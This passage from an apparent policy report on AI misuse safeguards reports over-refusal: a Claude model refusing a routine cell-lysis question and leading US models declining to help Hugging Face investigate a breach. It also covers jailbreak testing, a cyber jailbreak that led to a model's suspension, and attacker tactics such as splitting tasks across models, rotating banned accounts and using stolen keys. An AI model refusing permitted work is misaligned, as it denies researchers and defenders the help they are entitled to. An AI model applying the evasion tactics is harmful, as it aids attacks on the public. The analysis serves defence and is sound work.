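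Stored text could also reach people other than Anthropic's reviewers if an intruder stole it or a court demanded it. In May 2025, a judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not apply to business customers with zero-retention agreements, because there was nothing to preserve. Forrester adds that the 30 days match the period in the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing new models, and suggests that safety monitoring is moving closer to government visibility. That suggestion is less well founded than the concern about later legal demands, because the framework covers access to models before release and does not cover customers' conversations.

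A 30-day retention limit restrains the provider, but it can also erase evidence of threats that develop more slowly. Eight months passed between the ban on the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account and the shooting, and a patient group can spend more than a month on an intrusion. A provider can preserve some of this evidence by keeping flagged conversations for longer and storing only scores or brief summaries for the rest. A summary reveals less than the full text but still records what someone was interested in, so it needs a deletion date too.

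Anthropic also plans to let customers keep the retained data in storage they control, which could meet several of these objections. The customer could see each time Anthropic opened the records, and a thief who broke into Anthropic's systems would not find every customer's text in one place. But if the attacker is the customer, or has taken over the customer's systems, the attacker would control the evidence. The storage would therefore have to prevent anyone from altering or deleting records during the 30 days, and the customer would have to agree in advance to let Anthropic's checks run on them. Storing each customer's records separately would also make it harder to compare accounts, which is how investigators find coordinated campaigns. Anthropic would probably still need to hold a small set of signals centrally, such as flags and network addresses, and customers considering the offer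 should ask exactly what that set contains.

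## Testing the safeguards and repairing them after a failure

A developer can learn little from ordinary traffic about whether its filters and monitoring would stop a skilled attacker. Most users never try to get past them, and an attacker who succeeds may leave no sign. Developers therefore hire people to attack the safeguards, a practice called red-teaming, and build software that does the same.

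### What each kind of test can establish

The easiest test to run is a fixed set of harmful and harmless requests, which lets a developer compare refusal rates across models. OpenAI reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran such a set on GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra answered 95.3% of the harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol.

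A real attacker who is refused will try something else, which a fixed set of prompts can't do. OpenAI therefore also uses automated attackers that hold a conversation and adjust their strategy. The model passes these tests only if it gives no harmful help in any attempt. A model can also learn to resist the particular attackers used in its training, so OpenAI reserves some attackers for testing.

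Regression tests repeat known jailbreaks after the developer changes the model or its filters, because a change meant to reduce false positives can reopen an old weakness. OpenAI found no material regressions in Astra, but these tests can't reveal undiscovered weaknesses.

Developers search for new jailbreaks at scale. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years on a single chip. OpenAI reported 200,000 hours for Astra, but that figure covers only part of the search and excludes the computing used by the attacking models. The two totals therefore can't show which model OpenAI tested more heavily.

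Bug bounties attract testers whom the developer would not have thought to hire. When Fable 5 returned to service in July 2026, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers could submit cyber jailbreaks. Each valid report identifies a weakness to repair, but a lack of reports is harder to interpret, because the developer may not know how long people tried, and someone with a working jailbreak may choose not to report it.

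Government testers can examine parts of the system that a company wouldn't show the public. OpenAI gave the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policies on biological misuse. It also switched off some protections during testing so that AISI could probe the others separately. This shows which protections block misuse, which matters if an attacker later finds a way around one of them. But the arrangement is voluntary, so OpenAI still decides how much AISI can see.

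### Why "none found" depends on the effort

Four private companies tested Astra's safeguards through a special API that showed them which stage had blocked a request. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which are based on how much forbidden behaviour an attack unlocks and how much of its skill the model keeps. OpenAI's own testers, who could also read the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Publishing only the outside companies' result would have made Astra look much harder to break.

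Finding no jailbreaks in a test rules out less than it might seem to. Suppose testers work for 1,000 hours and find nothing. If people like them find jailbreaks at an average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of finding none is e^(−1000*r*). That chance is still 5% when *r* is 0.003, or one jailbreak every 333 hours, so the test gives good evidence only against higher rates. At that rate, a hundred attackers who each spent ten hours would find about three jailbreaks between them, and anyone who found one could post it online for others to use.

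The calculation also assumes that attackers are no better than the testers and that the developer tests the same system it releases. A useful report of a clean result therefore includes the number of hours spent testing, the testers' skill and access, and the version they attacked.

### The UK institute's measurements

AISI has published some of the best evidence on how much effort it takes to bypass safeguards. Its first results, in May 2024, didn't measure how long this took, because the safeguards hardly slowed anyone down. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reported that four language models gave harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases when researchers repeated basic attacks five times.

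| Published | Safeguards attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Four language models, with basic attacks | Harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases |
| December 2025 | Biology, in two models released six months apart | About 10 minutes for the older model, about seven hours for the newer |
| Spring 2026 | Cybersecurity, in GPT-5.5 | A universal jailbreak in six hours |
| July 2026 | Cybersecurity, in GPT-5.6 | Universal jailbreaks in every round before launch, some within hours |

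AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the rise from 10 minutes to seven hours as a 40-fold increase. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the British government called it a 40-fold improvement between model generations, which makes the progress sound more general than it was. The comparison involves two models and one subject, and AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

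In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, the leader of AISI's red team said that jailbreaking a model for biological misuse might take about five hours, while other forbidden topics in the same model took about 10 minutes, because companies had concentrated their defences on a few dangers. Times for the newest models from different companies ranged from 30 minutes to five hours. Reporting a single time for a whole model can therefore obscure that its developer barely protected some subjects.

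The six-hour attack on GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, so the public doesn't know whether the repairs worked.

Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI reproduced the attacks that AISI had reported and added protections against them. According to a summary of OpenAI's system card by Penligent, a security company, the jailbreaks supported long tasks such as developing exploits and seemed to leave the model's skill intact. AISI expected more testing to turn up similar methods. The protections made the reported attacks harder to carry out, but others may remain.

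The seven-hour figure from 2025 is for biology and the six-hour figure from 2026 is for cybersecurity, so the difference between them doesn't show that safeguards became slightly weaker. Testers' tools also improve, which means the same safeguard can be broken in less time without having changed. In February 2026, for example, AISI introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. AISI announced no newer time for any model in its posts from August to late November 2026.

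### Fable 5 goes offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. In the month before the release, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. SecurityWeek reported that someone publicly claimed a jailbreak shortly after the launch and that Anthropic disputed the claim. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners.

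At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. It required the company to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* identifies the Commerce Department as the source of the order. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

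Amazon's report that Fable 5's safeguards had failed to stop it from identifying software flaws led to the US directive that forced Anthropic to disable it worldwide. According to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*, the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon researchers had alerted US officials.

In a statement quoted in TechCrunch's *Anthropic shuts down Fable, Mythos models following Trump admin directive*, Anthropic disagreed that "a narrow potential jailbreak" justified recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. Weaker models matched Fable 5's results in Anthropic's later tests, which supported the claim that the jailbreak was narrow. One of those models was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, so blocking foreigners from Fable 5 didn't deprive them of the ability described in Amazon's report.

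The government explained its reasons much less fully. Its best argument, which officials didn't make publicly, is that on 12 June nobody could be sure how far the bypass extended. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, so only the safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. A bypass that worked on a routine task might have led to one that worked on a dangerous task. Suspending a hosted model is also reversible, while a major intrusion may not be.

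That argument supports a short suspension while the company investigates, but not an order that was based on nationality and gave no details. A malicious American could have used the same jailbreak, and Anthropic needed the details to start a repair. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI models and advised companies to consider whether they needed ways to establish their users' nationality.

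### The repair and the return

Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon over the next two weeks. On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was publicly available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

The main technical change was the new filter for the reported technique. Anthropic said that researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgement included the old safeguards, it is hard to reconcile with the decision to withdraw the model, although CAISI may not have tested them before the order.

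When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it acknowledged that the new filter would flag more harmless coding requests, but it gave no figure. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* noted that users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive.

Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help run tests. It promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, let them test the repairs, and provide computing power for government research.

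In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". He used the word "approve" even though the executive order signed ten days before the directive had set up only voluntary reviews. Anthropic asked for a transparent and lasting process that applied equally to all leading developers.

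After the shutdown, Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* advised law firms not to let critical work depend on a single model. The advice is sensible for users of any hosted service, and it also gives developers a reason to plan their response to a jailbreak before one appears. Switching off one risky function, or sending all security requests to an older model, would let most customers keep working without interruption.

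### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

The company and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious Amazon's finding was. After the return, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (none) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

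| What assessors score | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | The jailbreak works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the method takes months of specialist work | The method is already public |

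If the capability gain is zero, assessors rate the finding CJS-0 and stop. Otherwise, they add the four scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic lets them raise this level, but not lower it, if one output is dangerous enough by itself, no repair is likely soon, or the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with others. Without the first condition, a narrow and unreliable method would score low even if it revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

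Amazon's finding would probably rate CJS-0, since weaker models could do the same work in Anthropic's tests. The rating wouldn't settle who had been right, because Anthropic ran those tests itself and wrote the scale after the dispute. But the two sides could have started by running the same requests on a few other models. This check is quick, and it would have shown officials whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new.

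The draft is weaker on how to respond once a jailbreak has been rated. Anthropic intends the rating to guide its response, but it spells out a response only for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to devastate power grids or banks. In that case, it would start adding preliminary protections as soon as it confirmed the severity. It was also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. A company and a government could agree that a jailbreak was "high" and still disagree about whether to withdraw the model, which was the question in June.

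A rating can also change suddenly. A method that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability, but gets the full score if it leaks. The developer should therefore begin repairing a dangerous jailbreak while its rating is still low, because the method may leak before the repair is finished. In September, OpenAI said it was also working with industry partners on a common rating system. A shared scale would be more credible if people outside the affected company assigned the scores.

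### Holding back the next models

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them. He disclosed in November 2026 that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

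Some coverage confused the release pause with a separate decision to delay training the next model by at least six weeks, until January. The training delay was meant to improve alignment and protect the weights from theft, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The release pause applies to models Anthropic has already trained and lasts until the classifiers improve. It covers general release, so Anthropic could still offer the models to vetted users in the meantime.

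The stated condition for ending the pause is hard for outsiders to check. Amodei's announcement doesn't specify an acceptable rate of missed attacks, a limit on false positives or how many hours the classifiers must withstand. Anthropic could therefore resume releases after a real improvement or after deciding that its standard had been too high, and the public might not be able to tell which.

Amodei argues that a safety-minded company at the front of the field raises its competitors' standards. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's own standard is "still woefully inadequate", so setting an example doesn't justify speeding up the race. Others had criticised Anthropic before the announcement. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters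 gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared days earlier that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

Nolan also reported that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% after the essay appeared. The one-day rise reflects investors' reactions to everything in the essay, so it doesn't show that the company gave up little. Postponed launches cost a company sales, and few developers have publicly called their own filters inadequate. The decision also puts repair before launch, which is the right order because the developer can fix a weakness without taking a working product away from its customers.

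Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic has brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture with access similar to its employees', and that Amodei wants the law to require testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders. Anthropic could make the pause easier to trust by asking these evaluators to attack the improved classifiers before it resumes releases, and by letting them publish how many hours they spent, what access they had and what they found.

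## What determined actors can still do

Anthropic's release pause may produce better classifiers, but they only affect people who send requests to Anthropic. A determined attacker can switch to a model without classifiers, use somebody else's account, split the work into requests that look harmless, or return after a ban under a new name. An organised group can combine these methods, for example by giving the hardest parts of a job to a closed model through a stolen account and the rest to an open model on its own machines.

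### Switching to an open-weight model

Attackers who switch to an open model escape all four controls, because their requests no longer go to the developer's servers. A casual user can rent time on an open model from a hosting company for a few dollars. That leaves records with the hosting company, so a skilled individual with something to hide may rent chips and run a private copy. Organised groups and states can buy their own chips.

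Price deters almost no attackers from switching to open-weight models, though these models are less capable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the cost of a long simulated attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models.

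Determined actors may still be able to cause harm without the most advanced models. Software makers sometimes publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said malicious groups "don't need the most advanced frontier models to cause real harm", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*.

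Any attacker can use the best open model, so controls on a closed model can only remove the extra help it gives over the open one. Suppose a group has a 10% chance of breaking into a certain kind of network without AI, 30% with the best open model and 50% with the best closed one. Perfect controls on the closed model would only reduce the group's chance from 50% to 30%.

An open model's own safeguards do little to limit what determined actors can do, since anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. CAISI, the US testing centre, left the refusals in place for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused during ten exploit-development tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models CAISI tested. With the refusals removed, it would presumably have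 helped with more requests.

Attackers can also train an open model to be better at causing harm. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI tried this in 2025, training its own open model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below High for biological risk. That was a good reason to think gpt-oss added little danger at the time, but the result doesn't apply to the much stronger open models of 2026.

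Developers of open models can at least choose when to make new capabilities available to everyone. In August 2026, Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu, announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks while it finished security assessments. Baptista and Chen reported that it would also limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. Yet Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Verification is hard to enforce once anyone can retrain the model, so the delay was probably the more useful measure.

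### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding an open model and an older closed model that do about equally well on the same tests, then counting the months between their releases, so the estimate depends on which tests they use.

Epoch AI measures general ability with an index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, the best open models trailed the leading models by an average of four months, or eight points, between January and May 2026. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports a similar figure from a different public index.

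CAISI found a longer general lag of about six months. It used item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which tasks the models solve. CAISI also included a private programming test, on which GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 60.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2 just below Opus 4.8 at coding. The gap on CAISI's test may be wider partly because developers can't prepare a model for a private test.

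Cybersecurity has the most recent measurements. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's open model had matched Anthropic's restricted June model on three simulated company networks. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November.

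| Measured by | Method | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index of many benchmarks | Best open models since January | 4 months on average |
| yaroslavvb, June | Artificial Analysis's general index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July | General ability, by item response theory | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | Cyber ability, by the same method | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
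| AISI, July | 70 short cyber tasks with five attempts each | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Long attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October | Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Attacks on three harder networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 months to release, 5 to open weights |

AISI had measured a cyber lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap narrowed and has since stayed about the same. AISI gave less weight to the long attacks in July because it had fewer of them to compare.

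When closed models are improving quickly, open models that trail them by only a short time can still be much less capable. In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, which averaged 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. On ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws, K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 on average. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* took this as a sign that open models might be less of a threat than feared. Moonshot released K3's much stronger successor, K3.1 Pro, about three months after K3.

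By then the closed models had also improved. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards off.

None of these measurements shows how far open models lag behind in dangerous biology. CAISI's biology test measured whether a model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answer was correct. AISI warned against applying its cyber results to other abilities. Open models may be close behind in biology as well, but a detailed answer could still contain incorrect laboratory instructions.

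### Stolen and resold accounts

Attackers who want the stronger closed model can use someone else's account. Stealing one usually takes a skilled individual or an organised group, although careless owners sometimes leave their API keys in published code. Buying access from a reseller takes almost no skill, so casual users can do it too.

The owner of a stolen key pays for whatever the thief does with it. In 2024, the security company Sysdig described a trade in such access and estimated that a thief could run up more than $46,000 a day in charges on one victim's account. In a lawsuit made public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using customers' stolen keys to access AI services on its cloud and reselling that access to people who made harmful images. The French-speaking hacktivist and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates in Anthropic's 2026 report also used stolen keys.

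Vetting makes it harder to get an approved account, but it also gives intruders more reason to steal one. An intruder who takes over an approved defender's account bypasses the application, the identity check and the stricter filters. Hardware keys and limits on which network addresses can connect make this much harder. Spending limits on ordinary accounts cap the owner's loss and how much a thief can do before someone notices.

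Buyers also take risks, because an unauthorised reseller can read everything they send and receive, substitute a cheaper model or hand the records to the police. These risks would concern an espionage service more than they would a teenager.

### Requests that look harmless one at a time

To split a harmful task into innocent pieces, an attacker must know what the pieces are and how to fit the answers together. Most casual users can't do this, but skilled individuals, organised groups and states can. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign did it with Claude. The method is least useful to attackers in subjects they know little about. A chemist can break up a chemistry problem, but someone with no training may not notice that a piece is missing.

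Determined actors can use a weaker model to do some of the planning. In 2024, Erik Jones of Berkeley and colleagues paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that didn't. The weaker model handled the openly harmful parts of each task and passed the difficult but harmless parts to the stronger model. Together they produced vulnerable code and hacking scripts at much higher rates than either model alone. A filter on the closed model receives only the harmless parts, and better open models make it easier to divide tasks this way.

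Splitting a job into more requests gives a provider more chances to notice it. If a job takes 40 requests and each has an independent 3% chance of raising a flag, the chance of at least one flag is about 70%. Spreading the requests evenly over eight accounts doesn't change that figure, but it reduces the chance for each account to about 14%. The provider will probably ban one account and miss the rest unless it can link them, which would give it a good chance of finding the whole operation.

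Monitoring across accounts is the control that makes it harder for an attacker to split work among them, and it requires stored records. The attacker can respond by using several companies' tools or by waiting until the records expire. Companies can make the first tactic harder by sharing network addresses and payment details, but they will rarely want to exchange customers' conversations. Waiting delays the attack, which matters more to a criminal group with a ransom deadline than to a state.

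### Coming back after a ban

Anyone can try to return after a ban. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second ChatGPT account, and the distillers that Anthropic banned routinely replaced their accounts. A casual user may need only a new email address and phone number. Returning to a vetted programme is much harder because it requires another person's documents or a new employer.

The cost of returning after a ban depends on both the price of a new account and how long it lasts. A $20 account that lasts ten days costs the attacker $2 a day. If the provider catches each account after an hour, round-the-clock use costs $480 a day, which would deter most people but hardly trouble an organised group. It would also do little against a quick intrusion. In one ShinyHunters case, attackers took over a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, which would have cost $60 in accounts at the same rate.

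Account bans most disrupt operations that need continuous access for weeks, such as large-scale distillation or a propaganda network. To stop someone who needs access for only an afternoon, a provider has to make new accounts hard to open or limit what they can do at first.

### Do the controls only burden honest users?

If capable attackers can get around every control, the controls mostly restrict honest people. Defenders have good reason to complain about this. Axios reported that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the leading US models had declined to help.

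*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a question about a laboratory method for breaking open human cells in a patient's sample, which makes the microbes easier to study. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. The molecular biologist who wrote the question scored answers from two open models at 85% and an answer from the older Claude Opus 5 at 75%. The answer from one of the open models, made by DeepSeek, cost five cents, about twice as much as the refusal. One question marked by one person isn't enough to rank the models, but in this case an ordinary researcher got better service from a model with fewer controls.

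People can now download a model that, in the December test, roughly equalled one Anthropic restricted in June. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack with the model cost about $42. The model refused none of AISI's cyber tasks.

But attackers' behaviour suggests that they do lose something by switching to an open model. The criminals in Anthropic's report stole keys for Claude when they could have downloaded an open model for free. They may only have wanted someone else to pay for the computing, but it is at least as likely that Claude did the work better, in which case closing their access left them with a worse tool.

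Most attackers are also less determined than the argument implies. A 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point argues that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that they will depend on commercial and open-source tools, with cumulative rather than revolutionary effects. A service that keeps refusing requests and closing accounts isn't reliable, so controls should discourage such groups from using it. But the same preferences make cheap open models attractive, increasingly so as the models improve.

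The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. If an attack depends on such mistakes, somebody has a chance to prevent it, which counts against the claim that controls are futile. But a closed model's developer can do everything right and still fail to prevent an attack, because a distributor may offer an unsafe open model. Events may eventually show whether the paper's nine falsifiable predictions are right, but a forecast can't establish how many attacks the controls have stopped.

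Controls on closed models also let investigators use account records to trace the people who keep using those models. If a ban drives an attacker to a private copy of an open model, the provider can no longer monitor them, but letting them keep using the better, closed model in order to watch them would usually be worse.

The complaint is strongest where an open model already does the task well. A filter that stops Claude from explaining a routine laboratory method prevents almost no harm, because a competent answer is available elsewhere for five cents. The complaint is weakest for abilities that only closed models have, such as compromising AISI's hardest network. Controls keep these abilities from nearly everyone outside the approved groups, at least until an open model catches up. A developer should therefore retest its restrictions against each major open release and drop those that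 no longer withhold anything useful to an attacker.

### What a few months of delay can buy

OpenAI's case for restricting its cyber models depends on giving defenders a head start. In *The Defender's Window*, an August 2026 essay, OpenAI president Brockman estimated that open models were only a few months behind. In a cybersecurity plan, OpenAI calls the lead temporary and says advanced cyber abilities will almost certainly become available worldwide. The measured lag supports both statements. The value of the head start depends on what defenders do with it.

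Suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 severe flaws, defenders with access to it can fix 150 a month, and an equivalent open model arrives after four months. If defenders have access from the start, they fix 600 flaws before attackers can find them with the open model. If nobody has access, defenders fix none in that time, and the delay achieves nothing. Releasing the closed model to everyone on the first day also gives defenders no head start. If the open model arrives after two months instead, defenders with access from the start fix only 300.

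The benefit continues after the open model arrives, because defenders have fewer flaws left to fix and finish sooner. The last column below shows the number of flaw-months if defenders keep fixing 150 flaws a month. One flaw-month is one flaw left open to attackers for one month.

| Defenders' head start | Flaws fixed first | Flaws left | Later exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | About 3,330 flaw-months |
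| Two months | 300 | 700 | About 1,630 flaw-months |
| Four months | 600 | 400 | About 530 flaw-months |

With a four-month head start, defenders fix 60% of the flaws but cut the exposure by 84%. Two months cut it by 51%, so even a short head start is worth having. Slow approval and training waste much of that time, though. If they take a month, defenders fix 450 flaws with a four-month head start and only 150 with a two-month one.

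The most doubtful number in the example is the 150 fixes a month. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a security drive in which the company mobilised more than 250 people and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Few organisations can spare that many engineers or build the models they use. On a smaller scale, Brockman reports that he asked the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol to check his personal website, and it found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and spent an hour fixing them. Many were probably harmless on their own, but the result suggests that small defenders can do useful work without special access.

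A fix protects users only once it is installed. OpenAI found a gap between the fixes its engineers had approved and those running on its systems. The Firefox test suggests that if a defender publishes 600 fixes that customers haven't installed, attackers may be able to use each one to identify a target.

OpenAI says defenders have two advantages, a head start and the ability to give an AI agent direct access to their own code. The head start ends when an equivalent open model is released. Maintainers of open-source software don't have the second advantage, because attackers can read the same code.

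## Choosing a combination: three worked cases

| Control | What it limits | Which attackers it stops | Which it doesn't stop | Cost to honest users | Can a mistake be undone? | First sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waitlist or vetting | Who can use the model | Casual users, and people with an earlier ban | Impostors with good papers, insiders, thieves of approved accounts | Delay, paperwork, exclusion | A wrongful refusal, yes; a wrongful approval, only from then on | An approved account starts doing a new kind of work |
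| Hosting | Copying and altering the model | People who would strip out the safeguards | Thieves of the weights, distillers, users of open models | Dependence on the host, loss of privacy | Yes, until the weights leak | Data leaves the servers without explanation, or many accounts send similar prompts |
| Content filter | What the model will answer | Casual users, and anyone who asks openly | Skilled people with a jailbreak or a well-divided task | Refusals and weaker answers | The threshold, yes; an answer already given, no | Specialists complain, or a tester reports a jailbreak |
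| Usage monitoring | How long misuse can continue | Long campaigns and repeated probing | Quick intrusions, and patient groups with many accounts | Loss of privacy, wrongful bans | A ban, yes; harm done before the flag, no | An outsider reports the misuse first |

Filters and monitoring only work if the model is hosted, because anyone who downloads it can avoid them. Monitoring also has to be paired with some form of admission, so that banned users can't simply sign up again, and filters have to be paired with monitoring to catch the attacks they miss. Under trusted access, whether a filter should be loosened for a user depends on how well that user was vetted.

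### Why layers multiply less than they seem to

Multiplying the failure rates of several controls gives a good estimate of their combined strength only if the controls fail independently of each other. But attackers differ in skill, and those who can fool an admissions reviewer are often good at fooling a filter too.

In this invented example, one attacker in ten is skilled.

| Chance of getting past | Skilled attackers | The rest | Average |
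|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 80% | 20% | 26% |
| Filter | 50% | 2% | 6.8% |
| Monitoring | 90% | 30% | 36% |
| All three | 36% | 0.12% | 3.7% |

Multiplying the three averages gives an estimate that 0.6% of attackers get through, but 3.7% do, almost six times as many. The estimate is too low because each control changes the mix of attackers who reach the next one. Skilled attackers make up 10% of those who apply, 31% of those admitted and 92% of those who also pass the filter. As a result, monitoring misses 85% of the attackers who reach it, compared with 36% of attackers in general.

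This affects where a developer should spend money. Halving the filter's failures against unskilled attackers would reduce the total only from 3.71% to 3.65%, while halving monitoring's failures against skilled attackers would reduce it to 1.9%.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing controls both separately and together. Separate tests locate a weak component, while combined tests can reveal weaknesses that appear only when working components interact. The example suggests a combined test in which one skilled team starts at the sign-up page and tries to get past every control. The share of attempts that succeed is a better estimate of how often the combined controls fail than any product of separate scores.

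### A text model of GPT-3's ability

A company wants to sell access to a model that writes about as well as GPT-3 did in 2020 and can't browse the web or run code. The likely misuses are the ones OpenAI found then, such as spam, fake reviews and abusive stories. The model adds almost nothing to what attackers can already do, because anyone can download a far better one for free.

A waitlist would therefore waste effort. If 20,000 people sign up each month and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each, the company needs about 24 full-time reviewers. Even if they identify every one of 200 spammers, those spammers can run a better model the same afternoon. Reviewing each customer's product before launch fails for the same reason.

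The company still needs some controls, because it is responsible for what its own servers produce, whatever is available elsewhere. AI Dungeon showed how badly a service can go wrong without a filter, and many casual users won't bother to set up another model. The sensible combination is open sign-up, a daily limit on new accounts, a strict filter for sexual content involving children, and looser filters for everything else. Automatic monitoring can detect bulk activity, with staff reading only flagged text.

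Publishing the weights would also be reasonable, once the company has checked that the model doesn't repeat private information from its training data. The main reason to host the model is convenience for customers.

The company should tighten these controls if the product changes, for example if a customer builds a companion for teenagers or connects the model to a system that sends email. It should drop any filter category that produces many false alarms and stops almost no misuse.

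### A frontier model that can find and exploit unknown flaws

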